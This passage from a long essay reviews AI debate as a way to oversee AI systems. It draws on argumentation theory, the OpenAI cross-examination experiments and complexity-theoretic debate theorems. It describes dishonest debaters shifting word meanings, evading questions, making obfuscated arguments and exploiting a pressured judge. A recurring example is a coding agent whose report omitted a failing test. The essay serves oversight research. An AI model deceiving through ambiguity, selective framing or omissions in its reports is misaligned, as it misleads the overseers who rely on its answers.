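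In dialogues on politically charged topics, respondents who agreed with a standpoint rated attacks on it as much less reasonable than respondents who disagreed did, whether or not the attack broke a rule. Respondents were also more lenient towards a speaker who refused to defend a standpoint that already had the presumption in its favour. The average rating for refusing to defend a standpoint was 2.72 when the standpoint had no special status and 5.28 in disputes over accusations.

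These experiments give some reason to expect lay judges to punish crude violations, at least on topics they don't care about. They don't show that such judges find the right answer, because nobody asked the respondents who was right. They also don't show that the rules help to resolve disputes, and van Eemeren and colleagues themselves say that a norm's popularity cannot prove that it works.

### Starting without an agreement

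Public debates between people also usually skip the opening stage or leave it to the organisers. In November 2019, IBM's Project Debater gave the first speech on each side of a Cambridge Union debate on the motion that AI will bring more harm than good. Human speakers followed. The system built its speeches from about 1,100 short arguments sent in by the public. In *Debating with Robots*, Mitchell maps the event onto the four stages of a critical discussion and places these first speeches in the opening stage.

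That reading is generous. The speech for the motion said that AI will displace workers and the speech against it said that AI will create new jobs in some sectors, which can both be true. To find out whether they disagreed, the speakers would have needed to agree on how to weigh a lost job against a new one, and over what period. Mitchell acknowledges that the fit is imperfect and that in public debates a third party does much to frame the disagreement.

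Language models do not reliably look for common ground on their own. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT that they wanted to convince their parents to buy them a new smartphone. It offered persuasive tactics without first asking why they wanted one. They call this single example anecdotal, and newer models may behave differently. The researchers then instructed three models to play several characters, one of which had to challenge the user's starting points. All three models asked for the user's reasons before offering advice. A debate protocol could therefore include an opening stage just by telling the debaters to hold one.

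For instance, each debater could list the facts and definitions it accepts, and the judge would see which items appear on both lists. If Alice and Bob agree that a knowing omission is deception, Bob can no longer defend the agent by pointing out that every sentence in its report was true. They would then debate whether the agent saw the failing test, and the judge could consult the log.

Bob can anticipate this, though. He has no reason to accept a definition that will make him lose the debate, so he will propose a narrower one or refuse to agree to any. Under the rules of pragma-dialectics, the protagonist has no duty to defend a claim against an antagonist who refuses to agree on definitions. In a zero-sum game, that would reward whichever side preferred to have no discussion. Someone other than the debaters has to supply the definition, most obviously the person who asked the question.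 If that person doesn't know which definition they want, the debaters have at least discovered this before the judge votes.

### Debaters who cannot change their minds

Experimenters usually assign each debater an answer to defend, regardless of what it believes. Pragma-dialectics allows this because its rules govern what people commit themselves to in public, not their private beliefs. A debater can therefore defend an answer it thinks is false without breaking any of the ten rules. Visser and colleagues note that the person who put forward a standpoint normally defends it, though the parties may arrange things otherwise.

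Rule 9 of pragma-dialectics requires a debater to withdraw a claim once its opponent has conclusively refuted its defense of that claim, but most AI debate protocols give it no reason to. Suppose a debater gains 1 point for winning and loses 1 point for losing or conceding. If it has a 10% chance of persuading the judge, it loses 0.8 points on average by arguing to the end and a full point by conceding, so it should carry on.

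Developers could reduce the penalty for conceding. If a debater that conceded lost half a point and its opponent gained half a point, the game would still be zero-sum, but a debater would do better to concede whenever its chance of winning fell below 25%. This would shorten hopeless debates. But the debater would decide based on its chance of persuading the judge, not its chance of being right. An honest debater would therefore concede if the judge was confused, and a dishonest one would keep arguing if it had found a weakness in the judge.

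Jacobs defends competitive debate against the charge that people who want to win cannot be looking for the truth. He argues that debate is designed to test claims even though the debaters are motivated by winning, and that the judge's standards connect this motive to that purpose. The reasoning behind AI debate is similar, but Jacobs has in mind an expert judge listening to students. In an AI debate, the judge is weaker than the debaters, so the judge's standards have less control over which arguments win.

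AI debate also relies on a judge, a role that critical discussion does not have. Van Eemeren and Verheij (2017), in *Argumentation Theory in Formal and Computational Perspective*, define argumentation as an attempt to make a standpoint acceptable to "a rational judge who judges reasonably", but they mean the other party to the dispute, whom the arguer treats as such a judge. In a critical discussion, Alice has to convince Bob, starting from premises that he accepts. In AI debate, she can ignore what Bob accepts and concentrate on convincing the judge, who took no part in any opening stage.

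Competitive debate needs a judge because a third person can end a dispute when neither side will yield. Jacobs cites an old instruction to judges of student debates to decide on the merits of the debate and disregard the merits of the question. A judge following it must give the win to a skilled team defending a false claim if its opponents miss the flaw. AI debate needs a judge who decides on the merits of the question. The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used for their judges encourages this, but it requires an answer key. Without one, a judge could easily start rewarding the better performance.

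### Conditions beyond the rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat their ten rules as first-order conditions for resolving a dispute, and they add two kinds of higher-order condition that must also hold. Second-order conditions concern the arguers, who must be able to reason soundly and be willing to listen to criticism and give up a standpoint that fails. Third-order conditions concern the arguers' circumstances. Both sides must be able to speak freely, without threats, and neither may use its power or status to force agreement.

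AI debate is meant to work without the debaters' good will, by rewarding them for exposing each other's mistakes. If it works, this is an advantage over critical discussion, since nobody knows how to verify an AI system's good will. But it makes debate depend more on the debaters' ability. If only one debater understands the evidence, the other cannot expose its mistakes, however strong the incentive. Two copies of the same model are well matched in ability, although one side may still be harder to argue for.

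Third-order conditions apply to the judge as much as to the debaters. When a company holds a debate on whether its new model is safe to release, the judge may be an employee who knows that a "no" will delay the launch. Both debaters could follow all ten rules and the verdict would still be suspect. A debater could also learn to exploit this pressure, for example by dwelling on the cost of delay when the question is only about safety. This breaks the relevance rule, but the judge has a personal reason not to notice.

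### Can people follow every rule and still be wrong?

The philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel object that two people can conduct a flawless critical discussion and reach an absurd conclusion. *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges* (Garssen and van Laar, 2010) quotes their example of two voters who both believe that the most handsome candidate should win an election. The voters disagree about who that is, discuss it according to the rules and agree to vote for candidate C. They have resolved their dispute, but they had no good reason to judge politicians by their looks. The same can happen if both people accept a bad form of reasoning, such as the gambler's belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely.

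Biro and Siegel conclude that a theory of good argument needs standards of knowledge as well as rules of conduct. Arguments should lead from truths or justified beliefs to new ones. In *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument*, Lumer likewise objects that people can follow the rules and still reach false or unjustified beliefs.

Garssen and van Laar accept that the result of a critical discussion depends on its starting points, but deny that this is a defect. They reason that people argue mostly when they have no agreed way of establishing the truth, and that when a matter is in dispute, somebody has to decide which beliefs count as justified. They would not rule out even the voters' premise in advance, since handsomeness might turn out to indicate political strength. Anyone who doubts the premise can make it the subject of a separate discussion.

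Pragma-dialectics is stricter about forms of reasoning. A form of argument must help the parties test claims and find errors, even if they already agree to use it. If it doesn't, they reach at most a "pseudo-resolution". This requirement deals with the gambler example but not with the example of the two voters.

The two sides disagree about what arguments are for. Garssen and van Laar follow Karl Popper's critical rationalism, which aims to find errors in our beliefs rather than give them secure foundations. They argue that if every belief needs a justification, the justifications must go on forever, run in a circle or stop at something that people accept without one. Biro and Siegel think this problem can be overcome. In their 2010 reply, *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, they say that Garssen and van Laar have in effect conceded the main criticism, because a conclusion can be reasonable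 by pragma-dialectical standards and plainly unreasonable as a belief. Garssen (2023) has since defended pragma-dialectics, and Siegel (2024) answered in *Arguing About Arguing With Arguments*.

For overseeing AI systems, the critics are right about questions that have a correct answer. When a developer asks whether a program contains a security flaw, agreement between two debaters is useful only as evidence about the program. The defenders have a stronger case on contested questions. Van Eemeren and Verheij observe that argumentation has no major role when another method can readily settle the matter. But nobody can look up how much weight a patient's age should carry in allocating the last intensive-care bed. If the verdict includes its starting points, the hospital can at least see which value judgments it would be accepting.

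Shared mistakes are a particular risk when both debaters are copies of one model. Suppose they debate which of two drugs works better, and both rely on a clinical trial with faked data. If neither knows about the fraud, competing will not expose it. If Bob knows, and the trial favours Alice's drug, he will want to tell the judge. Under a strict opening stage, he might already have accepted the trial as a starting point and have to wait for a separate discussion to challenge it. In an ordinary AI debate, he can raise the fraud at his next turn.

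The lack of an opening stage therefore has one advantage, which a protocol that added the stage would need to preserve. Debaters could challenge an agreed starting point if they gave new evidence against it, and the judge would settle that challenge before returning to the main question. The judge could then list the remaining starting points in the verdict, so that someone outside the debate could check them.

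## Can a protocol stop debaters from shifting the meaning of words?

A protocol can make it risky for a debater to use a word in one sense and defend it in another. A team at OpenAI designed one in 2019 and 2020, after human debaters had defended false answers in this way. In this protocol, which the team called cross-examination, each side can question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later part of the debate. This can hold a debater to one meaning, but it cannot reveal what the person who posed the original question meant. The evidence that it works is a theorem and some worked examples.

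### Why free-text debate failed

Barnes and colleagues used people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood physics argued before a judge who did not. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended a worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little calculation. They looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right, and that no single insight could settle.

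In the first debates, the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, judged the transcripts. The team planned to compare these workers' accuracy with that of judges who saw no arguments and judges who read a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer.

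The team then replaced the statistical comparisons with a simpler target. Judges should choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. A small improvement over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had a systematic advantage.

Dishonest debaters kept evading questions. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with a new question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides often just repeated the most persuasive parts of their arguments.

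A dishonest debater could also control how everyone approached the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true. The honest debater seemed to do worse when they could only attack this breakdown than when they presented their own case. The team therefore had both sides write at the same time and required each to build a case as well as attack the other's.

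### Narrowing the debate to one objection

The new format forced the debaters to focus on a single disagreement:

1. One debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. Each gives two to four subclaims in support, using at most 250 characters in total.
2. Each debater objects to the other's subclaims, or to the way they fit together.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
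4. The next round is about one of the challenged objections and nothing else.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides whether the last claim is better with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this round wins the whole debate.

Somebody has to choose the objection in step 4. At first the team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the rules under bad conditions. When the choice went to a random side instead, a dishonest debater could return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate might never end. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) described a fix in which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose. Barnes explained the reasoning in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times and regain them by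 winning, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a flaw.

The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so the judge treats anything both sides accept as true and decides the debate on strong evidence of a lie. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy under this assumption, it is the best way to play. Early in training, though, both AI debaters may be dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives neither of them a reason to become slightly more honest.

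Concessions are also hard to interpret. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded. But an honest debater should challenge an objection only if they are more likely to win the challenge than to win the debate with the objection conceded, so they might concede a bad objection because it does little damage.

### How an ambiguous claim survives a challenge

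Narrowing the debate made ambiguity easier to exploit. Debaters could rarely explain an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters, and the judge saw one piece of an argument with little of its context.

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to prove Y and argues in two steps:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

A debater can argue that X is true and that X implies Y, while using X with two meanings: X1, which is true but does not imply Y, and X2, which implies Y but is false. If the opponent challenges the first claim, the debater says that X meant X1, and if the opponent challenges the second, that X meant X2. No single meaning supports both claims, but the debate follows only the claim that was challenged, so the judge sees a successful defence either way. Philosophers call a similar trick the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to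 a modest one under attack.

A debater could shift the meaning of a word when arguing about the coding agent that left a failing test out of its report. Suppose the testing tool had cut off its output, so the agent never saw the failure. Alice argues that the agent withheld the failure, and that withholding a failure is deception. If Bob challenges the first step, she says she meant only that the report did not mention the failure, which is true. If he challenges the second, she says "withheld" means knowing about the failure and keeping quiet, which would be deception but is not what the agent did.

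The judge can't simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters have the same character limit and also say ambiguous things.

Barnes and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims there are nine. After one round, the dispute narrows to the claim that five of them are no larger than 10. The true number is four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. To reach five, the dishonest debater can say there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Whether each count is right depends on whether "between" includes the endpoints.

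| Numbers that "between" includes | Primes between 0 and 5 | Primes between 5 and 10 | Where the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 2, 3, 5 | 5, 7 | Both counts are right, but adding them counts 5 twice. |
| The upper end only | 2, 3, 5 | 7 | The second count is wrong. |
| Neither end | 2, 3 | 7 | Both counts are wrong. |

The argument fails on every reading, but which step fails depends on the reading. If the honest debater attacks the second count, the dishonest one can include both ends and list 5 and 7. If the honest debater attacks the addition, the dishonest one can include only the upper end, so no number appears twice.

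The honest debater can prevent this by asking what "between 5 and 10" means before choosing what to attack. In the example, the dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then attacks the second count, since 7 is the only prime in that range. If the range had also included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition.

The same thing happened in debates about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but the displacement doesn't increase.

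### Questioning a copy that has not seen the rest

Asking one question about primes is easy. In a long debate, though, a debater who hears the question late already knows which answer would help. Cross-examination removes this knowledge:

1. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever that debater makes a statement.
2. Later, the opponent asks the copy about the statement, in up to 200 characters.
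3. The copy answers without seeing anything that happened after it made the statement.
4. The opponent can put the same question to about ten fresh copies, which cannot communicate with one another.
5. The opponent uses the answers to decide which step to challenge, and can quote any of them to the judge.

The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge only has to read the answers that a debater quotes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the procedure as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking the opponent to commit to whether a statement is true or false.

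In effect, a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant straight after making it. A dishonest copy does not know whether its opponent is about to challenge "X is true" or "X implies Y", so it cannot choose the meaning that suits the challenge. If every copy chooses X1, the opponent attacks the second step, and if every copy chooses X2, the opponent attacks the first. If the copies disagree, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. When copies choose between the two meanings at random, the chance that ten answers include a contradiction is 99.8%. When they favour one meaning 90% of the time, the chance is about 65%.

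Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but this was unworkable because an opponent can ask about too many things. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater without the later knowledge.

Cross-examination can also partly replace the opening stage that AI debate lacks. Debaters can ask each other to commit to claims early and build up a pool of claims that both accept. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) takes "effect rules" from argumentation theory to specify how each new argument changes a debater's commitments. It argues that commitments usually favour the debater who describes the world accurately, because a true account is easier to keep consistent.

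Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI team designed two substitutes. In one, a debater surprised by an answer could take the debate back to the point where the disputed term first came up and continue from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In the other, each debater had a partner who read the debate only as far as the disputed statement and then answered questions about it. This gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant.

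### What the complexity theorem adds

The 2018 proof that two perfect debaters can help a limited judge solve any problem in PSPACE requires that they can describe each stage of a computation in full. Suppose a computation runs for an exponential number of steps and uses more memory than the judge could ever read. A dishonest debater misreports the result and gives a short description of the halfway point. In the first round, the honest debater can still find the faulty half, because only one detailed halfway state follows correctly from the beginning and only one leads to the false result. The honest debater asks for a bit on which the two differ, and the answer shows which half to challenge. After two or more moves, however, the debaters have only short descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch. A huge number of middle states may fit some reading of the start, and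 a huge number may fit some reading of the end, even if none fits both. The honest debater can no longer find the faulty half with a manageable number of questions.

Cross-examination lets the honest debater question a copy of its opponent, saved at the start of the debate, about any bit of any state in the computation. If the copy answers consistently, it has in effect committed to a complete record, although nobody has written that record down. The honest debater finds a step where the record breaks the rules and narrows the debate to that step. The judge then checks only the few bits involved.

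This extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger.

Like the 2018 result, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that this assumption leaves open whether real models could carry out the strategy, and whether limited computing power might favour the liar. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with no limit. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. The honest model must still be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had enough time. *Debate is efficient with your time*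 (2026) uses cross-examination to reduce the number of things a judge must look up from polynomial to logarithmic.

Barnes and Christiano had already lowered their expectations by the end of 2020. They concluded that if debaters have only polynomial computing power, the judge can trust only answers in MA, roughly those with a proof short enough to check directly. One reason is that a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offer partial remedies.

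The theorem also covers only one kind of unclear language, the kind caused by missing detail. A short description of a computer's memory is ambiguous because it leaves out bits that have definite values. More bits would not remove the vagueness of a word like "tall".

### Where cross-examination can fail

One question may not be enough to settle what a debater means. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could include the air bubble or leave it out. It could refer to the volume under the waterline or to the displacement that the iceberg's weight causes. "Weight" has two reasonable meanings in physics, and the displacement could count only water or also air. These four independent choices give 16 possible meanings, and a single answer might settle only one of the choices. Barnes and colleagues hoped that repeated questions would deal with such cases, but called their argument for this "hand-wavy".

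A debater can also avoid committing to an answer, for example by replying that a claim C is neither true nor false because its wording is wrong. Barnes and colleagues expected this to backfire, because if the debater later relied on C, the opponent would show the judge the earlier reply. They still thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the protocol. The judge also has to distinguish honest objections from evasive ones, since the wording sometimes really is wrong.

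An honest debater can also seem to change a word's meaning through one careless reply if the opponent can ask ten times and quote the worst answer. The opponent can make this more likely by asking obscure questions.

Training may also be unstable. A dishonest debater benefits when all its copies agree on answers that its opponent cannot predict, even though the opponent is a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, in which teammates must make the same move without communicating in secret. They thought this game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle on a stable strategy.

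A protocol that kept every claim accurate would still not control everything the judge learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater under cross-examination can win with accurate claims while selecting and framing them to serve a hidden aim.

Finally, cross-examination reveals what a debater meant, which may differ from what the questioner meant. In the debate about who won the US Open in 2022, Alice's copies would consistently say that she meant men's tennis, and Bob's copies would consistently say that he meant golf. The judge would find no contradiction and still have no basis for choosing between them.

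The OpenAI team ran into a mild form of this problem when debaters were unsure what a physics puzzle allowed them to assume. The team added a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and answered questions about the puzzle's wording. The question-definer could read other puzzles from the same set to learn their conventions, but did not see the debate or the answer. Barnes and Christiano thought arguments over definitions were mostly a by-product of their experiment. In practical oversight, such arguments may be the main difficulty, and the question-definer would need the authority to decide what the question means.

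### Asking which answer is better

Two further changes dealt with claims that are hard to call true or false, and with true claims that mislead.

Barnes and Christiano give the example "The King of France is bald." France has no king, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. Their protocol avoids the issue by asking which of two answers to a question is better. If the question is whether the King of France is bald, "France has no king" is a better answer than either "yes" or "no". Each debater breaks the question into subquestions and answers those, and the opponent can propose a better answer to any subquestion.

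This helps only if debaters can choose their own answers. "Better" also needs a standard. The 2019 rules used accuracy and helpfulness, which can conflict. For example, a precise account of a physics problem may be more accurate than a rough one but less helpful to a layperson.

Probabilities need special treatment. If the honest estimate is that a claim is 98% likely to be true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the overconfident answer will look better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed scoring debaters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, using a rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily. Under a logarithmic rule like the one Michael and colleagues used for judges, the honest debater would score better on average, at about −0.14 compared with about −0.27 for the overconfident one.

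The other change allows a debate about whether the subclaims support the answer. A dishonest debater might make only true statements that together suggest something false. An opponent who has to attack one of those statements loses. The protocol therefore adds a question to every round: given these subquestions and their answers, which answer to the main question is better? An honest debater can then accept every statement and challenge the conclusion. In the coding agent example, Alice could accept that each sentence in the agent's report was true but deny that this made the report honest. However, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that a debate about the debate may sometimes be harder to judge than the original question.

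The experiments could not show whether these repairs work on vague questions, because the team discarded or rewrote puzzles that turned out to be underspecified. The team also avoided questions whose answers the debaters knew only from observation. A puzzle about slinkies, for example, caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. The remaining puzzles tested whether a debater could exploit ambiguous words on the way to a definite answer.

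### Experiments since 2020

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no figures for judges' accuracy with and without it. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, posted in August 2020, the team invited outsiders to try to break the protocol and offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters. They also began accepting only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. By December, obfuscated arguments had become their main concern. Barnes told Filan that they thought they had fixed the ambiguity problem, but also said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work.

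No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of cross-examination with AI debaters, although saving and restoring a copy is far easier with a model than with a person. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), each debater wrote two speeches, both at the same time as its opponent. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters three rounds but forbade them to concede, so a debater could not accept a sound objection and narrow the debate to the points still in dispute.

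The most similar existing work is *LM vs LM* (2023), in which one language model questions another to check whether its statement is correct. This substantially improved the detection of factual errors, which suggests that models can ask useful questions. But unlike debate, this setup has no opposing debater who gains from an ambiguous answer, and the questioning model decides the result itself, so no weaker judge has to interpret the exchange.

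Another experiment with AI debaters, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals barely changed how well the judge labelled answers. But the tasks were in code and logic, where a debater has few chances to change what a word means, so rebuttals might matter more in disputes where meanings can shift.

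## What is a correct verdict when the question is vague or contested?

When a question is vague or contested, the correct verdict is often something other than "yes" or "no". A judge may be able to give a range of answers, a separate answer for each reading, or a recommendation about how to use a word. Sometimes the judge should give no verdict. Holding debaters to one meaning does not remove this problem. Philosophers have several accounts of such disputes, which imply different verdicts. The theorems about AI debate mostly avoid the problem by requiring human judgement to point clearly to one answer.

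### Borderline cases

The man in Oslo who is 181 centimetres tall is a borderline case of "tall". English speakers could draw the line between tall and not tall at many heights without misusing the word. Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gives a standard account of borderline cases, known as supervaluationism. On this account, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

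Suppose any cut-off for "tall" from 178 to 188 centimetres is acceptable. The man counts as tall under some of these cut-offs but not others, so a judge who votes for either debater is making the answer up. But the judge can answer some questions about groups. If 12 players in a squad of 20 are at least 178 centimetres tall and five are at least 188, the number of tall players is between five and 12. "At least five players are tall" is true and "at least 13 are" is false. If one debater says eight and the other says nine, the judge can correctly give the range but can't pick a winner.

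The theory has some awkward consequences. Wherever anyone draws the line, there is an exact height at which men start to be tall, so the theory counts "there is such a height" as true even though no particular height is the right one. It is also vague which cut-offs are acceptable. Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994) defends the main rival view, that "tall" has a sharp boundary nobody can know. If Williamson is correct, one of the debaters is right about the man in Oslo, but the judge cannot find out which. On either theory, training on the verdict would reward a guess.

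### Disputes about words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposes a test for disagreements that are only about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for something they still disagree about. If they can't find anything, the dispute was probably verbal.

In the debate about the coding agent that left a failing test out of its report, a moderator could forbid "deceive" and its synonyms. Alice would then say that the agent saw the failure, left it out and knew that the user would assume every test had passed. If Bob agrees with all of this, they may have nothing left to argue about. The only correct verdict is then "yes if deceiving includes knowing omissions, no if it requires a false statement." If Bob denies that the agent saw the failure, the dispute is at least partly about the facts.

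The test can give the wrong result. Chalmers thinks some concepts, perhaps including "ought", are so basic that no other words can express a disagreement about them. Suppose two people disagree about whether the agent ought to have mentioned the failure. If the moderator bars "ought", they might have no other way to state their disagreement, so it would look verbal even though it isn't.

A dispute about a word can also be worth having. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for arguments in which each side uses a word in its own way to promote that use. Suppose the company retrains any model that deceives users. Alice and Bob agree about everything the agent did, but whether the company retrains it depends on the definition of deception. Alice can argue that a narrow definition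 would let agents mislead people with carefully chosen true sentences. Bob can reply that a broad one would get agents retrained for writing short reports, which always leave something out.

Here the judge can correctly recommend a definition for the company's purpose, using the likely consequences of each definition as evidence. The verdict should read "the company should count knowing omissions as deception". This is different from finding that the agent deceived its user, and if developers recorded it that way, they would lose the reason for the verdict. A different purpose, such as deciding whether the user deserves a refund, might call for a different definition.

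### Contested concepts and deep disagreements

W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) is about words such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice", whose proper use people dispute endlessly and with good reasons on each side. These words express approval, and the achievements they describe have several parts that people can rank differently. Gallie also requires the rival users to look back to a shared model of the achievement, because otherwise they might be using one word for two different things.

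Suppose the question is which of two towns is more democratic. The first settles most matters by referendum, and most residents vote. The second leaves decisions to a council, but its voters regularly vote out unpopular councillors. The judge can decide that the first town does better on participation and the second on accountability. The judge can also rank both above a third town with a hereditary mayor and no votes, which does worse on both. The judge can report how the ranking of the first two depends on how much weight each criterion gets, but can't correctly name a winner.

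Robert Fogelin was more pessimistic. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) claims that people can argue productively only if they share background beliefs and ways of settling questions. When two sides disagree about that background, they have no common ground to reason from and can only try to persuade each other. If the dispute over the last intensive-care bed is a deep disagreement, Fogelin's view implies that the judge should decide nothing, because a vote would reward persuasion.

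In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Richard Feldman replies that a rational resolution doesn't require a winner. If neither side has the better reasons, both should suspend judgement, and an argument that brings them to do so has succeeded. A judge in the debate about the bed could therefore correctly return "undecided", an option that a protocol with two fixed answers does not offer. The hospital still has to give the bed to somebody. It might hold a lottery, but that wouldn't be neutral, because many defenders of equal claims were arguing for a lottery in the first place.

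### Human judgement as a random answer

In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a program that always gives a definite answer. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is more realistic because it lets human judgement vary. It represents people as a random oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question in one step. This one answers "yes" to a given question with a fixed probability, as if it picked a person from a pool each time and asked them.

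Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and gives the debaters a plan for reviewing the studies. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. "Clear" is vague, so raters will sometimes disagree. In outline, the debate works like this:

1. At each step that needs a human judgement, Alice states the probability that a rater would say "yes". For one study, she says there is a 75% chance that a rater would find a clear flaw.
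2. The debaters generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to turn the 75% into a "yes" or a "no" for this step.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, raters vote on that one study. Alice wins if the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step of the plan gives the verdict.

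Alice has to predict how people would divide over the flaw, but she doesn't have to show that the flaw is clear. Her prediction can be correct even when neither "yes" nor "no" would be a correct answer. This is a sensible way to handle a vague step in a longer argument.

The final answer has to be more decisive. The plan as a whole must produce "yes" with a probability above 2/3 if the correct answer is "yes", and below 1/3 if it is "no". The theorem doesn't cover anything in between. For example, a plan might have a single step, which asks one informed person at random whether the younger patient should get the bed. If informed people split 52 to 48, the plan produces "yes" 52% of the time. The debate would still end in a verdict, but the theorem gives no reason to trust it.

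Developers could make the guarantee apply again by changing the question. If the plan is to ask 121 people and take the majority answer, a 52% share for "yes" in the wider pool is just enough to produce "yes" about 67% of the time. But the question is now a factual one about what most informed people think. The 48% who disagree need not have made any factual mistake, and a different pool, such as nurses instead of hospital managers, might favor "no".

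A question can also satisfy the theorem but be defective. Suppose that 70% of raters think "Did Carlos Alcaraz win the US Open in 2022?" is about tennis, and the rest think it is about golf. The plan produces "yes" 70% of the time, which is within the theorem's guarantee, even though the raters who say "no" are right about golf. The oracle's probabilities measure how much people agree, but not why they disagree. A 75% share for "yes" could mean that three in four people are certain, or that everyone is unsure and would say "yes" three times in four.

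### What the guarantee costs

In the theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require the plan to be *K*-Lipschitz, because small errors in predicting people's answers can add up over a long plan. If the oracle's probabilities all shift by at most some small amount, the probability of a final "yes" must shift by less than *K* times that amount. *K* is about 1 for a plan that asks one random person, but it can reach 1,000 for a plan that asks 1,000 people and reports whether an odd number said "yes", because a single changed answer flips the result.

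The number of human judgements needed to settle a challenge depends on *K*:

- *d* = 150*K*, rounded up
- tolerance = 1/(4*d*)
- number of judgements = 192 × *d*² × ln 100

With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the tolerance is 1/600, so the raters' share must match Alice's forecast to within about 0.17 percentage points. This takes 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 judgements, or about 19.9 million. The paper has "log 100", but its proof works only with the natural logarithm, which limits the chance of a misleading sample to 2*e*^(−ln 100), or 2%. A base-10 logarithm would reduce the number of judgements to 8.6 million but raise the limit on that chance to 27%.

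These constants could be tightened, because the proof uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a tighter standard bound, would reduce the count to about 3.3 million, which is still far more than any human panel could supply for one debate.

The theorem is more informative about how the number of judgements grows. That number does not depend on the length of the plan if *K* is fixed, but it rises with the square of *K*, so debate saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For the poll of 121 people, *K* is about 8.8 and the formula gives about 1.5 billion judgements, so it would be better to hold the poll.

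The honest side then wins with a probability of at least 60%. Developers could raise that to about 95% by repeating the debate roughly 70 times and taking the majority result. In the proof, an honest Alice also predicts the share of people who would say "yes" to within 1/1,200 at every step when *K* = 1. That precision seems very demanding for a question like "Is this flaw clear?", where a slight change of wording could plausibly shift the share by several percentage points.

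### Arguments that small errors can overturn

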